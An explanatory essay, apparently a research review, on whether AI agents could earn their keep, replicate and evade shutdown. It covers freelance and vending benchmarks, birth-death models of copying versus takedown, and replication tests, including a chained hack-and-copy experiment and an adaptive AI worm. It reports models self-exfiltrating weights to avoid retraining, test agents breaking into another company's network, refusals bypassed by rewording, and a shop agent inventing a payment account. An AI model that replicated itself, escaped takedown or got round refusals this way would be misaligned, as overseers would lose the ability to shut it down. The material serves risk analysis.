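At 2.5 per cent, the agent would keep running longer if it attempted no jobs. The result also depends on the price of the server and how much work is available. If the server costs $2 an hour, the break-even rate becomes 17.6 per cent, and even the agent in the last row loses $9 a day. If the server costs $1 an hour but the agent can find only five jobs a day to attempt, the break-even rate is also 17.6 per cent, and the agent in the last row loses $4.50 a day.

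### Why a profitable agent can still go broke

The condition concerns averages, so an agent can meet it and still run out of money. With the same $50 jobs and $4 attempts, an agent that succeeds at one job in ten gains $1 per attempt on average, ignoring the cost of its server. If it starts with $100, it can afford 25 attempts, and the chance that all 25 fail, leaving it with no money, is 0.9²⁵, or about 7 per cent.

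One success doesn't make it safe, because $50 buys only twelve more attempts and another losing run may follow. To find the chance that the money *ever* runs out, let *y* be the chance that the agent's balance at some point falls $4 below its present level. Nine times in ten this happens immediately, because the next attempt fails. One time in ten the attempt succeeds and leaves the agent $46 richer. Its balance must then fall by $50, which is 12.5 steps of $4, and the chance of that is roughly *y* multiplied by itself 12.5 times. Therefore

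*y* = 0.9 + 0.1*y*^12.5

and the solution below 1 is about 0.96. An agent with $100 is 25 steps from zero, and 0.96²⁵ is about 0.36. So more than a third of these agents eventually go broke, though every one of them is profitable on average. With $200 the figure is about 13 per cent, and with $400 it is under 2 per cent. Ordinary firms hold cash for much the same reason.

The calculation favors the agent because it assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. In practice, failures would cluster. If a marketplace suspends the agent's account, the agent loses every job there on the same day, and Qu and colleagues count suspensions and changes of platform policy among the main risks that agents already face. They also note that agents build on their own earlier output, so a small mistake early in a long piece of work can spoil everything after it. The agent would still have to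 pay for its server during a run of failures.

Qu and colleagues answer the objection that agents cannot support themselves by arguing that an agent need not be profitable all the time or at everything. It could specialise in a narrow kind of work, or operate only when work pays. This is a fair point about average profit, but an agent that switches off its server to save money needs something else to switch it on again, and that must also run on a machine that somebody pays for. A very small program on a very cheap machine might be enough, so dormancy greatly reduces the agent's running costs but does not eliminate them.

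### What agents can earn from freelance work

A claim that an AI agent has made money can mean three things. The agent may have finished a simulation with more simulated money than it started with, run a real business in which people did some of the work or paid some of the costs, or earned real money from strangers and covered all its costs without help. Self-sustenance requires the third, but most of the available evidence is about the first two.

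The most careful measurements come from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, product design, audio production and data analysis. Most of the projects are samples of completed work bought from freelancers. For each one, the agent receives the written brief and the input files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. They agree with one another about 94 per cent of the time. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some large projects raise the average cost to $633.

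The best agent in the original tests, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent of the money, so Manus did better on the cheaper work. It earned an average of $7.17 across all 240 attempts. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the leaderboard for the test, agents in these early runs could spend up to $30 on a project. Neither source gives average spending, but an agent that used a quarter of its allowance ($7.50) on each project would have made a loss.

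Scores rose quickly within a year of the launch. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5, compared with a previous best of 4.17 per cent. Part of the increase comes from a better set-up, which gave each agent a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised its work until it was good enough or the budget ran out.

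Whether Fable 5 would have broken even is less clear. It would have earned about $100 per attempt if the projects it completed were of average value, or about $45 if they were as cheap as the ones Manus completed. The Center for AI Safety let it spend up to $150 per project, a limit chosen so that most attempts would finish below it. Its actual spending could therefore have been more or less than it earned. Qu and colleagues complain that no comprehensive benchmark measures revenue and operating cost together, and this case illustrates the problem.

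These earnings are also hypothetical. No client on Upwork, a large online freelance marketplace, hired the agents, although Qu and colleagues cite the Index as showing agents completing freelance projects there. The agents worked from stored briefs for projects that people had already finished. They didn't have to find a customer, agree on a price, build a reputation or wait for payment, and Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client. But an agent seeking income could choose the work it does best, whereas the Index tests agents on a broad sample of projects. Even the early agents did well at making logos, editing audio, writing reports and programming interactive charts. The Center for AI Safety also found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so an agent might earn most from jobs that take a person a long time but that a machine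 can do quickly.

To choose well, an agent must know when its work is good, and the evidence that agents can do this is weaker. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human evaluations of earlier models. The judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own malformed 3D model. In the $50 example, an agent that relied on such a judge would expect to gain $4.95 per attempt but would lose 88 cents.

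Newer models are more capable, but a partly finished job may earn nothing. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting about two thirds of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the successors to both, along with four other models, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An agent without a sponsor has nobody to fix the remaining third, whereas an employer with staff to fix it may still find the work valuable.

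### Shops and trading

Running a business also involves buying stock, setting prices and not running out of cash. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested these abilities by giving language models a simulated vending machine to manage. Each step is easy, but the models often did worse as a run went on. Some, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs, for instance after misreading a delivery schedule or forgetting an order, and rarely recovered. An agent that makes money on average can therefore still go broke through its own mistakes, as it can through bad luck. The score counts cash and unsold stock but leaves out the cost of running the model, so a profitable run doesn't show that the agent could have covered that cost.

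Researchers have since made the simulations longer and more varied. *AutoVend* (2026) lists a second version of Vending-Bench that lasts a simulated year, a competitive version in which several agents each run a machine, and 2026 benchmarks set in online stores and a supermarket. A simulated year is a better test of persistence than a single job. But the simulated customers follow rules that a programmer wrote and can't invent new ways to cheat the shopkeeper.

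In 2025, Anthropic's Project Vend tested whether its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 could run a small shop with real customers. The shop was in Anthropic's San Francisco office and ran for about a month, with help from Andon Labs, the company that made Vending-Bench. The model chose products, set prices and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, let employees talk it into discounts, and for a time asked customers to pay into an account that it had made up. In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better tools for tracking stock and costs, and opened shops in more places. Weeks with a loss became much rarer, but the shops still needed people to do the physical work and sort out some of the problems. They also had unusually friendly customers and a landlord that wanted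 the experiment to continue.

Project Vend is therefore evidence about making a profit with human help. The same is true of an example Qu and colleagues take from LinkedIn. The post's author reported that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At $1 an hour, running the agent for a week would cost $168, leaving about $32 for everything else, including the time of the person who built it. The post is a single unaudited report, and its author had an incentive to mention a good week rather than a typical one.

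Cryptocurrency projects make the strongest claims that their agents can earn money without help. An agent can hold a wallet and trade at any hour without handling physical goods. One early example, Truth Terminal, is a chatbot that manages a social media account and a wallet. But Qu and colleagues observe that most such systems depend on one source of income, usually issuing a novelty coin, and could lose it if a platform changes its rules. A coin can also become valuable because people find the idea of a rich chatbot entertaining, in which case its price is poor evidence that the agent can sell useful work.

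In 2026 researchers at IC3, an academic initiative on cryptocurrencies, surveyed more than 1,900 projects that advertise AI agents. As The Defiant reports in *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence of Autonomous On-Chain Trading*, most platforms showed no clear evidence that an agent was trading by itself, although the projects' coins had a combined value of over $3 billion. People who held the coins lost $191.7 million in total, while the top 1 per cent took 81.4 per cent of the gains. Some agents may still have been trading, since outsiders may be unable to tell a program's trades from a person's. But a coin's value evidently can't show that an agent is earning enough to keep running, because much of the money comes from people betting on the coin.

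None of these cases clearly shows an agent covering all its costs for long without help. Qu and colleagues accept that fully self-sovereign agents don't yet exist, and they attribute this partly to the difficulty of earning enough money. They expect the difficulty to delay such agents but not prevent them, because models are becoming more efficient and computing power cheaper. The rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent on the Remote Labor Index makes that expectation more credible than it was in April 2026, when they wrote the paper and cited only the lower figure.

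### Whether competition keeps agents poor

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks that even if agents learn to earn a living, the cost of running them will limit how far they spread. Most software, unlike a large language model, costs almost nothing to run once written. Ball calls the running cost the only limit on replication that is intrinsic to AI, and expects people to devise and enforce most of the others.

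Ball considers self-sovereign agents inevitable, so he doesn't offer this as a reason to relax. He distinguishes them from rogue agents, citing the incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the network of Hugging Face, another AI company. In his terms, those agents were rogue because they acted without anyone's approval. They weren't sovereign, because they kept running on the computers of their sponsor, OpenAI, which could have shut them down at any time, and they didn't try to obtain other computers.

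Ball expects some sovereign agents to take freelance work, and competition among them to push the price down until it provides only "subsistence". In the $50 example, an agent that succeeds 15.8 per cent of the time at $4 an attempt can accept any price above $25.32 without losing money on its attempts. If there are many such agents, they will undercut one another until the price is near $25. An agent that succeeds only 8 per cent of the time would break even on its attempts at $50, but at $25 it loses about $2 on each one. The better agents survive but have almost nothing left to save or spend on copies.

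If a self-sovereign agent runs a model that anyone can rent, a customer can rent the same model and try the job herself for $4 an attempt, an option Ball doesn't discuss in this argument. The agent can charge more only if it adds something, such as skill in setting up or checking the work. It also competes with sponsored agents, whose work a company may sell below cost for years to win customers.

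Evidence from human freelancers gives this some support. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) summarises a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand for the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7 per cent after ChatGPT appeared. Freelancers' profiles, including their education, job history and client ratings, became about 7.8 per cent less useful for predicting who would be hired, while hourly rates became more useful, apparently because clients were paying more attention to price. However, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with Upwork, finds larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Both companies benefit from that conclusion, but both findings could be true, since routine work may become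 cheaper while clients pay well for people who can do something new with AI. Agents would then face subsistence prices only until they could do the better-paid work, and competition among many copies would eventually lower prices there too.

If Ball is right about subsistence, legal competition helps people trying to control such agents. Agents without savings can't pay for many copies of themselves, and a modest rise in the price of computing power or a few refused payments would stop them. Screening customers and payments would therefore work better against them than against an agent with enough savings to run for a year.

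Ball worries that agents short of money will look for better-paid work, which is sometimes crime. He guesses that many self-sovereign agents will commit crimes or help others to commit them. Qu and colleagues similarly worry that an agent that starts out harmless but keeps adjusting its methods to raise its revenue may drift into illegal work because that work brings in more, even though nobody designed it to. They think that training a model to respect legal and ethical limits makes this less likely but can't rule it out, especially under constant financial pressure over long periods.

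Neither source has figures for what an agent could earn from crime. Criminals lose income when they cannot spend stolen money or when platforms close their accounts. If crime were easy for agents, competition would presumably lower its returns too. Ball says he is very uncertain how much crime to expect, and even whether there will be few self-sovereign agents or an enormous number. He thinks the answer depends partly on laws and institutions, which help determine what is profitable.

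More fundamentally, his argument about running costs applies only to agents that pay them. An agent that runs on computers without their owners' permission, as a worm does, has no server bill to cover, so a lack of money would not stop it from spreading.

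## Copying faster than copies are shut down

If an agent runs on computers it doesn't pay for, their owner may find it and switch it off. It survives only if it has already started copies elsewhere, and the copies persist as a group if new ones appear faster than people remove them. The same condition applies to agents that pay for their computers, but an existing copy must be able to afford each new one before it starts.

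### A simple model of copying and removal

Suppose every running copy makes new copies at an average rate of *a* a day, and people shut down running copies at an average rate of *b* a day, which is the takedown rate. Mathematicians call this a birth-death process and use the same model for bacteria. The probability that a population of *n* copies eventually dies out is

(*b*/*a*)ⁿ if *a* is greater than *b*, and 1 otherwise.

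To see why, let *q* be the chance that one copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. Either someone shuts the copy down before it reproduces, which has probability *b*/(*a* + *b*), or it makes a second copy first, which has probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). In the latter case there are two lines of descent and both must fail, with probability *q*². Therefore

*q* = *b*/(*a* + *b*) + *aq*²/(*a* + *b*)

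The solutions are 1 and *b*/*a*, and *q* is the smaller one. If there are *n* copies, all *n* lines must fail, and the chance of that is *qⁿ*.

Suppose new copies appear at 10 per cent a day and people remove 8 per cent a day. The population then grows by about 2 per cent a day on average and doubles in about 35 days. A population that starts with one copy still dies out with probability 0.8, because somebody will often find the first copy or two before they have multiplied. With ten copies the probability is about 0.11, and with fifty it is about one in 70,000. Early removals therefore matter far more than late ones. Shutting down nine of the first ten copies raises the chance of eliminating the population from 0.11 to 0.8, while shutting down nine of a thousand changes it very little.

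If removal rises to 12 per cent, the population instead halves about every 35 days and is certain to die out eventually. With 1,000 copies at the start, there would still be about an even chance that at least one was running nine months later.

The chance that the copies die out depends on the ratio of the removal rate to the copying rate, and the speed of growth depends on the difference between them. If copies appeared at 20 per cent a day and people removed 16 per cent a day, a line starting from one copy would have an 80 per cent chance of dying out, but the population would double on average in about 17 days. Showing that copying can outpace removal therefore doesn't show that the population will grow quickly.

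### What a limit on resources does

No population can double forever, because each copy needs a machine. A simple way to include this is to suppose that there is room for *K* copies and that the creation rate falls in proportion as the population approaches *K*. If *N* copies are running, each makes new ones at the rate *a*(1 – *N*/*K*). The population stops growing when this equals *b*, which happens at

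*N* = *K*(1 – *b*/*a*)

With daily rates of 10 per cent for copying and 8 per cent for shutdown, the population settles at 0.2*K*, or about 2,000 copies if there is room for 10,000. People still shut down about 160 a day, and the remaining copies replace them.

A resource limit therefore caps the population without eliminating it. If governments confiscated half the available machines, the population would fall from 2,000 to 1,000 and stay there. Raising the takedown rate from 8 to 9 per cent would have the same effect, and raising it to 10 per cent would eventually eliminate the copies without confiscating anything. A very low limit can also eliminate them. If there is room for only 50 copies, the population settles at about ten, and random fluctuations wipe it out in about nine months on average. With 2,000 copies, that would take astronomically long.

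Measures that restrict resources can also slow copying. An identity check that slows every purchase of computing power lowers *a* as well as *K*. With removal at 8 per cent, a fall in the creation rate from 10 to 7 per cent would wipe out the population.

*Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, describes a population of this kind. Self-copying AI systems first appear in mid-2026 and number about 100,000 by November 2026 and about a million by the following April, which implies a doubling time of roughly 45 days. The population reaches "saturation" when bottlenecks make further growth difficult. Governments cannot eliminate the copies without closing most data centres, which would cost too much, so they go after the most harmful ones. In the scenario, one cloud company notices its suspicious customers and, instead of reporting them, secretly sells access to the model they are running.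 This illustrates why a supplier might not cut off a system that pays it, though the scenario is not evidence about real systems. In early October 2026, shortly before the date by which the scenario has 100,000 copies, the published evidence on copying still came mainly from controlled tests.

### Copies that fail together

The model assumes that people find and remove copies one at a time. In practice, one company can remove many at once. OpenAI, for example, had the power to shut down every agent that took part in the Hugging Face break-in. Suppose 900 of 1,000 copies rent machines from the same cloud company, and the company closes all their accounts. At 2 per cent growth a day, the remaining 100 need about 115 days to get back to 1,000. If a loss of this size happens every three months, the population shrinks over time, even though more copies are made than removed on every other day.

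How easily a company can shut down an agent's copies depends on what the agent has to copy. *Personality self-replicators* (2026) considers agents like those that run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools and accounts. A few small text files define such an agent, and it runs on somebody else's model. Anyone can copy these files, so such agents could spread much more easily than agents that have to steal the weights of a leading model, which is difficult. The company that supplies the model can refuse every copy it recognises, but *Personality self-replicators* still expects these agents to be about as hard to shut down as computer viruses, and warns that evolution could quickly make the problem worse.

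Online commenters on the post disagreed about how long companies would keep this means of control. One pointed out that an agent could switch model suppliers or fall back on a model with public weights, and that a sufficiently varied population of agents would then be very hard to stop. Another answered that public models were still poor at long tasks, which left the few companies with capable models in a strong position. He agreed that this would change as public models improved, but doubted that variation alone would make the agents successful, since most lineages may go extinct.

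An agent that holds its own weights is harder to cut off but has to move much more data to copy itself. One model tested in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) has weights that take up about 119 gigabytes and runs on a machine with two high-end graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. Most computers connected to the internet couldn't run a copy. A population of these agents would probably grow more slowly than a population of text-file agents but lose fewer copies to any single decision.

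### Can anyone stop them buying computing power?

Much of the early debate used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning that an AI system copies itself without help and adjusts to what it encounters. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argued that researchers were neglecting this danger. He wanted a nonproliferation treaty and feared that the world was approaching a point of no return. Critics replied that the copies would constantly have to fight off attempts to detect them and shut them down. A commenter on Segerie's piece added that people would meanwhile be deliberately deploying millions of other models, some on very sensitive tasks, and that these seemed more worrying.

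In November 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, published the analysis *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. According to Air and colleagues, METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Hjalmar Wijk, who does threat modelling at METR, also tried to define roughly how capable a model must be before its ability to replicate and adapt becomes a significant risk.

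The practical dispute was whether anyone could stop such agents from buying computing power. One participant in the online discussion thought it would be hard to keep them from making money through crime but fairly easy to keep them from spending it on GPUs, and that a larger population of them would be easier to detect. Others answered that nobody keeps track of many of the GPUs around the world, and that some companies rent them out with few identity checks. One said he had rented three eight-GPU servers the previous week without being asked to prove his identity. A country that wanted the business might also keep its rules lax. If the copies worked in dozens or hundreds of separate groups, the police might never find them all, as has often happened with insurgencies and networks of hackers.

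The participants disagreed less than it seemed. Those who thought complete shutdown would be difficult also thought that the world could deny rogue agents most of its GPUs, and that the agents' position would worsen as governments and companies handled new chips more carefully. In the model's terms, they expected a low ceiling on the population and a takedown rate that might be too low to remove every copy. This may reassure somebody worried about a catastrophe, because a small population has little computing power to cause one, but it is less reassuring to somebody who wants to guarantee that no copy is running anywhere.

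Each copy of a very large future model would need between eight and twenty of those eight-GPU servers, according to rough estimates in the same discussion. A customer who rents that many is easier to notice than one who rents a single machine, so people may find it easier to limit copies of the most capable models than copies of small ones.

AI companies have meanwhile given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic at first listed it among the abilities that would require stricter safeguards, then made it only a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the list in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release. Both companies made these changes while models' scores on replication tests were rising.

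### What tests of copying have found

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results from RepliBench, the institute's set of 20 tests. They cover obtaining computing power and a model's weights, starting a copy and keeping it running. Tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying time on a cloud company's machines. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

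The best models were good at simplified versions of the early stages of self-replication, such as obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing a copy and keeping access to the machine. The UK AI Security Institute judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent must complete every stage in order without anybody noticing. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time, if the stages are independent and each allows one attempt. The institute's judgement covers models released up to October 2025, so it is weak evidence about newer ones.

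Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence. They asked each agent to break into a nearby machine that had a deliberate weakness, install a working copy of a model there and check that it responded. The table shows success rates for some of the models they tested. Their published percentages leave out runs in which the model refused to take part, but the last column counts those refusals as failures.

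| Model | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% (9 of 124) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% (16 of 59) |
| GPT-5 | 0% (0 of 47) | 0% (0 of 50) |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% (12 of 82) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% (2 of 36) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% (29 of 40) |

Each Qwen model copied its own weights, which are public. The GPT and Claude models cannot reach their own weights, so they copied Qwen's. Their results are evidence that a capable agent can install a model on another machine, but not that GPT or Claude can escape from the company that runs it. Claude Opus 4 broke into the target every time but rarely installed a working copy, whereas Opus 4.6, released nine months later, usually did both. Refusals offer limited protection when the weights are public, because anyone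 can retrain the model not to refuse. Air and colleagues also found that describing the task differently was sometimes enough to avoid a refusal.

The researchers then tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one trial, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy making the next. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without any human help, and the researchers then stopped the trial. In repeated tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell to 9 per cent for the second copy in a chain and 6 per cent for the third, again excluding refusals.

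A 6 per cent success rate would end most chains quickly if each copy had only one attempt, but an agent could make many. Air and colleagues point out that each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, while a typical company takes ten days to detect an intruder. On those figures, an agent that tried once an hour would make about 14 copies before anybody noticed it, and copying would far outpace removal.

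That calculation assumes an endless supply of suitable targets, which may not exist on the internet. The researchers supplied the targets in their experiment and told the agent which machine to attack. Each machine had enough GPUs, one easy weakness, no security software, and login details stored where a successful intruder could find them. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable machines with GPUs is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they didn't test this. The one-hour copying time therefore applies only after an agent has found a good target. The creation rate in the birth-death model also has to include search time, which nobody has measured.

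These tests also do not show that a model would copy itself without instructions. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no model do so spontaneously in its evaluations. Some experiments have provoked attempts. Air and colleagues cite one from 2024 in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training. But the lack of spontaneous attempts matters much less for a worm, because its author would instruct it to spread.

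### A worm that runs on stolen computing power

An ordinary computer worm carries a fixed set of attacks, and people can stop it by repairing the flaws it exploits. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype that uses a language model to devise a new attack for each machine. They designed it to run a public model on the GPUs of machines it has taken over. If an attacker released such a worm, further copies would cost the attacker nothing, and no AI company could stop it by closing an account.

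The worm ran 15 times on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, for seven days each time. On average it gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4 of them, about 62 per cent of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. The worm could also exploit flaws that became public after its model was trained, by reading the published descriptions. On three extra machines with such flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

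Single attacks by the worm often failed. In *Import AI 467*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Clark multiplies the success rates for finding a weakness, exploiting it and installing a copy, and gets about 37 per cent for a complete attack. The worm spread further than one would expect from that figure because other copies kept trying the machines where earlier attacks had failed. In an ordinary company network, the copies might have fewer chances to retry before somebody noticed them.

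Nobody tried to remove the worm during these trials, so they measured the creation rate with a takedown rate of zero. The population grew more slowly than the simple model predicts. It rose in roughly a straight line at first, which suggests that extra copies did not speed up the spread in proportion, and then slowed as only the machines that were difficult to infect remained. The worm took about five days to reach half the network. In the last two days it gained roughly two machines a day with about eighteen copies running, which is growth of a little over 10 per cent a day. By this rough estimate, owners who cleaned more than about a tenth of the infected machines each day would have shrunk the population at that stage. They would also have had to repair each machine's weakness, or the remaining copies could have infected it again.

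Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the network was unusually easy to attack. Every machine had at least one deliberate weakness, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could reach all the others. Dividing a network into separate sections would limit how far a worm could spread from any one machine. On the other hand, the team chose not to give the worm any means of hiding, and a criminal would have no reason to leave this out. The researchers also note that the worm is slower than ordinary worms because it has to run the model hundreds of times for each target. This gives defenders more time to respond, but that time will shrink as models and chips get faster.

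The main trials didn't test whether the worm could sustain itself, although the abstract describes the threat as "self-sustaining". To run several trials at once, the researchers supplied all the worm's inference from a shared pool of GPUs. In a separate test, the worm set up the model on a captured GPU machine and started a new copy there in 22 of 32 attempts. Together, the results make a self-sustaining worm plausible, but the researchers warn that a real one might have spread more slowly because it would have had to wait for its first few GPUs.

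Guan and colleagues also say the worm has no single point of control whose removal would stop it. That is true if the worm holds many GPU machines, but only five of the 33 machines in the test network counted as having GPUs. Copies on smaller devices are designed to send their queries to a GPU machine and wait for answers. If the owners disconnected those five machines, the other copies would get no answers unless they could reach the attacker's own machine or a GPU somewhere else.

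## Chips, power and repair: what a system cannot yet make for itself

A worm can take over other people's GPUs, and an agent with money can rent them, but neither can manufacture them. Replacements come from factories that people run, so even an AI system without a sponsor relies on a whole industry. Whether this keeps the system under control depends partly on how much of the industry could run without people, and partly on how long existing machines would last without new supplies.

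### From the mine to the data centre

The supply chain begins at mines that yield unusually pure quartz. Factories refine the quartz into silicon and cut it into thin discs called wafers. Chip factories (fabs) use lithography machines to print circuits on the wafers. Some fabs make processors, and others make the memory chips that hold a model's weights while it runs. The finished servers go into data centres, which need electricity, cooling and network cables for as long as they operate.

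People still work at every step. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagree about how soon machines could do all of this work. Lee points to scattered, irregular jobs such as mining, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables, and pulling cables through crawl spaces. He supposes that machines already do most of the routine work in a chip fab, but says somebody has to be there at night to fix them.

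Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees. Neither has calculated the number, and Cotra would like somebody to map the whole chain and track how the number changes.

### Closure

In 1980 a NASA team studied whether a factory on the Moon could build copies of itself from lunar soil. Its report, *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), treats this as a problem of closure, the share of its necessary inputs that a productive system can make for itself. If the factory cannot make every one of its components, it cannot reproduce without outside help.

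The team required closure in matter, energy and information. A factory that made all its own parts but took instructions from Earth would lack closure in information. Today's AI systems are in almost the opposite position, since they can write software and help with designs but cannot make chips or build power stations. The team rejected a nuclear power station as too heavy and too hard to copy, and chose solar cells, which the factory could make along with its other goods. A factory must also produce enough, quickly enough. Even if it can make every part of a robot, it will run out of robots if it builds one a month while two wear out.

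Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that some kinds of production could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure. Engineers called the remainder "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are hard to make. A percentage based on mass therefore understates how much a factory depends on chips, because a lunar factory could make 96 per cent of its own weight and still have to import every computer that ran it.

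The last few per cent also take the most raw material. The NASA team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of machinery. For the three mixtures of materials it considered, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil gave more than 90 per cent closure. Full closure took 2,984 kilograms for an 84-element mixture based on US industry, but only 45 kilograms for a factory designed to use 18 elements. The team concluded that importing the last 5 to 10 per cent might often be cheaper, and that a factory meant to be fully independent should use common, easily extracted elements. An AI system trying to do without human suppliers might likewise choose simpler machines than people use now.

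The list of parts may also never end, because making one part may require a machine that contains new parts of its own. Suppose the list starts with 1,000 kinds of part and each requires half a new kind on average. The full list is then 1,000 + 500 + 250 and so on, for a total of 2,000. If each part requires 0.9 of a new kind, the total is 10,000, and if each requires one or more, the list never ends. The team noted that the world's industry evidently achieves closure, since existing machines can make all the others. But that industry includes human workers, and the team did not know how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

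Full closure would not by itself put a factory beyond control. In one of the team's designs, people could override the factory's command system "at any time by external means". They would need to do so early, because the factory could grow very fast. The team calculated that a 100-ton starter factory that used all its output to grow could produce over a million tons a year after ten working years.

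### When one missing part stops everything

Suppose a factory makes 99 of the 100 parts in a robot and buys the last one, a chip. If no part can stand in for another, the number of robots it can build is

output = min(*x*₁/*a*₁, *x*₂/*a*₂, …, *x*₁₀₀/*a*₁₀₀)

where *x* is the supply of a part and *a* is the number of that part in each robot. The scarcest part sets the limit. Once the factory has used its last chip it builds nothing, even though it has 99 per cent closure.

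With a substitute, the factory's growth slows instead of stopping. Suppose each of the 99 parts takes an hour to make and one more hour of work earns enough to buy the chip, so a robot takes 100 hours. If the factory can make a crude substitute for the chip in 20 hours, a robot takes 119 hours and output falls by 16 per cent. If the substitute takes 1,000 hours, output falls by about 91 per cent, but the factory can still grow.

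An AI system cut off from human suppliers might have reason to make chips with simpler, slower lithography equipment than human firms use. The most advanced fabs print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using some of the most complicated machines in industry. Electron beams can draw patterns at least as fine with much simpler equipment, but they work so slowly that matching a modern fab's output would take an enormous number of machines. Human firms have no reason to build a fab like that.

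Withholding an input therefore limits an AI system most when that input is hard to replace, however small its share of the cost. Even then, the system can look for a substitute until its stocks run out.

### How long the chips would last

Suppose *M* chips arrive each year, and a share *d* of the chips in use fails or goes out of service each year. If there are *N* chips in use, the stock grows by *M* – *dN* a year. It stops growing when losses equal deliveries, which happens at

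*N* = *M*/*d*

If an owner receives 10,000 new chips a year and loses 20 per cent of its stock each year, the stock settles at 50,000, and all the new chips then go to replacing old ones. To run 100,000 chips, the owner must either receive 20,000 a year or make each chip last twice as long.

If deliveries stop, the stock after *t* years is the starting stock multiplied by e^(–*dt*), where *d* is the annual loss rate, and it halves in 0.693/*d* years. At a continuous loss rate of 20 per cent, halving takes about three and a half years. If instead a fifth of the chips running each January are gone by December, it takes 3.1 years. At the continuous rate, about 18,400 of the original 50,000 chips are still running after five years and 6,800 after ten. Cutting off the chip supply therefore acts more slowly than cutting the power, which stops the chips at once.

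This limit could take effect even more slowly, because much of the chip loss may be voluntary. Owners often retire working chips because better ones are available, and would presumably stop if they couldn't buy more. If only 5 per cent of the chips failed each year, the stock would take about 14 years to halve. Better software could also make up for lost hardware. Cotra suggests that AI systems could at first fit more copies on the same chips by making themselves smaller or their code more efficient, though she expects these gains to run out eventually. With a 20 per cent loss rate, the number of copies per chip would have to grow by about 22 per cent a year to keep the total constant.

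However, the formula counts only chips. A data centre with working processors still stops if its cooling pumps or transformers fail and nobody can replace them. And if an AI population is expanding, a cut-off in chip supply affects its growth much sooner than its survival, because additional copies need new chips.

### Cotra's test of self-sufficiency

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died, starting with whatever chips, power stations, factories and robots it already had. Surviving on old chips would not be enough, because the population would have to repair and eventually replace all of this equipment to avoid shutting down. To keep growing, it would also have to find new materials and sources of energy as the old ones ran short, and cope with hazards such as geomagnetic storms and the heat and pollution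 from its own industry. Cotra thinks this would require science and technology well beyond what people have now.

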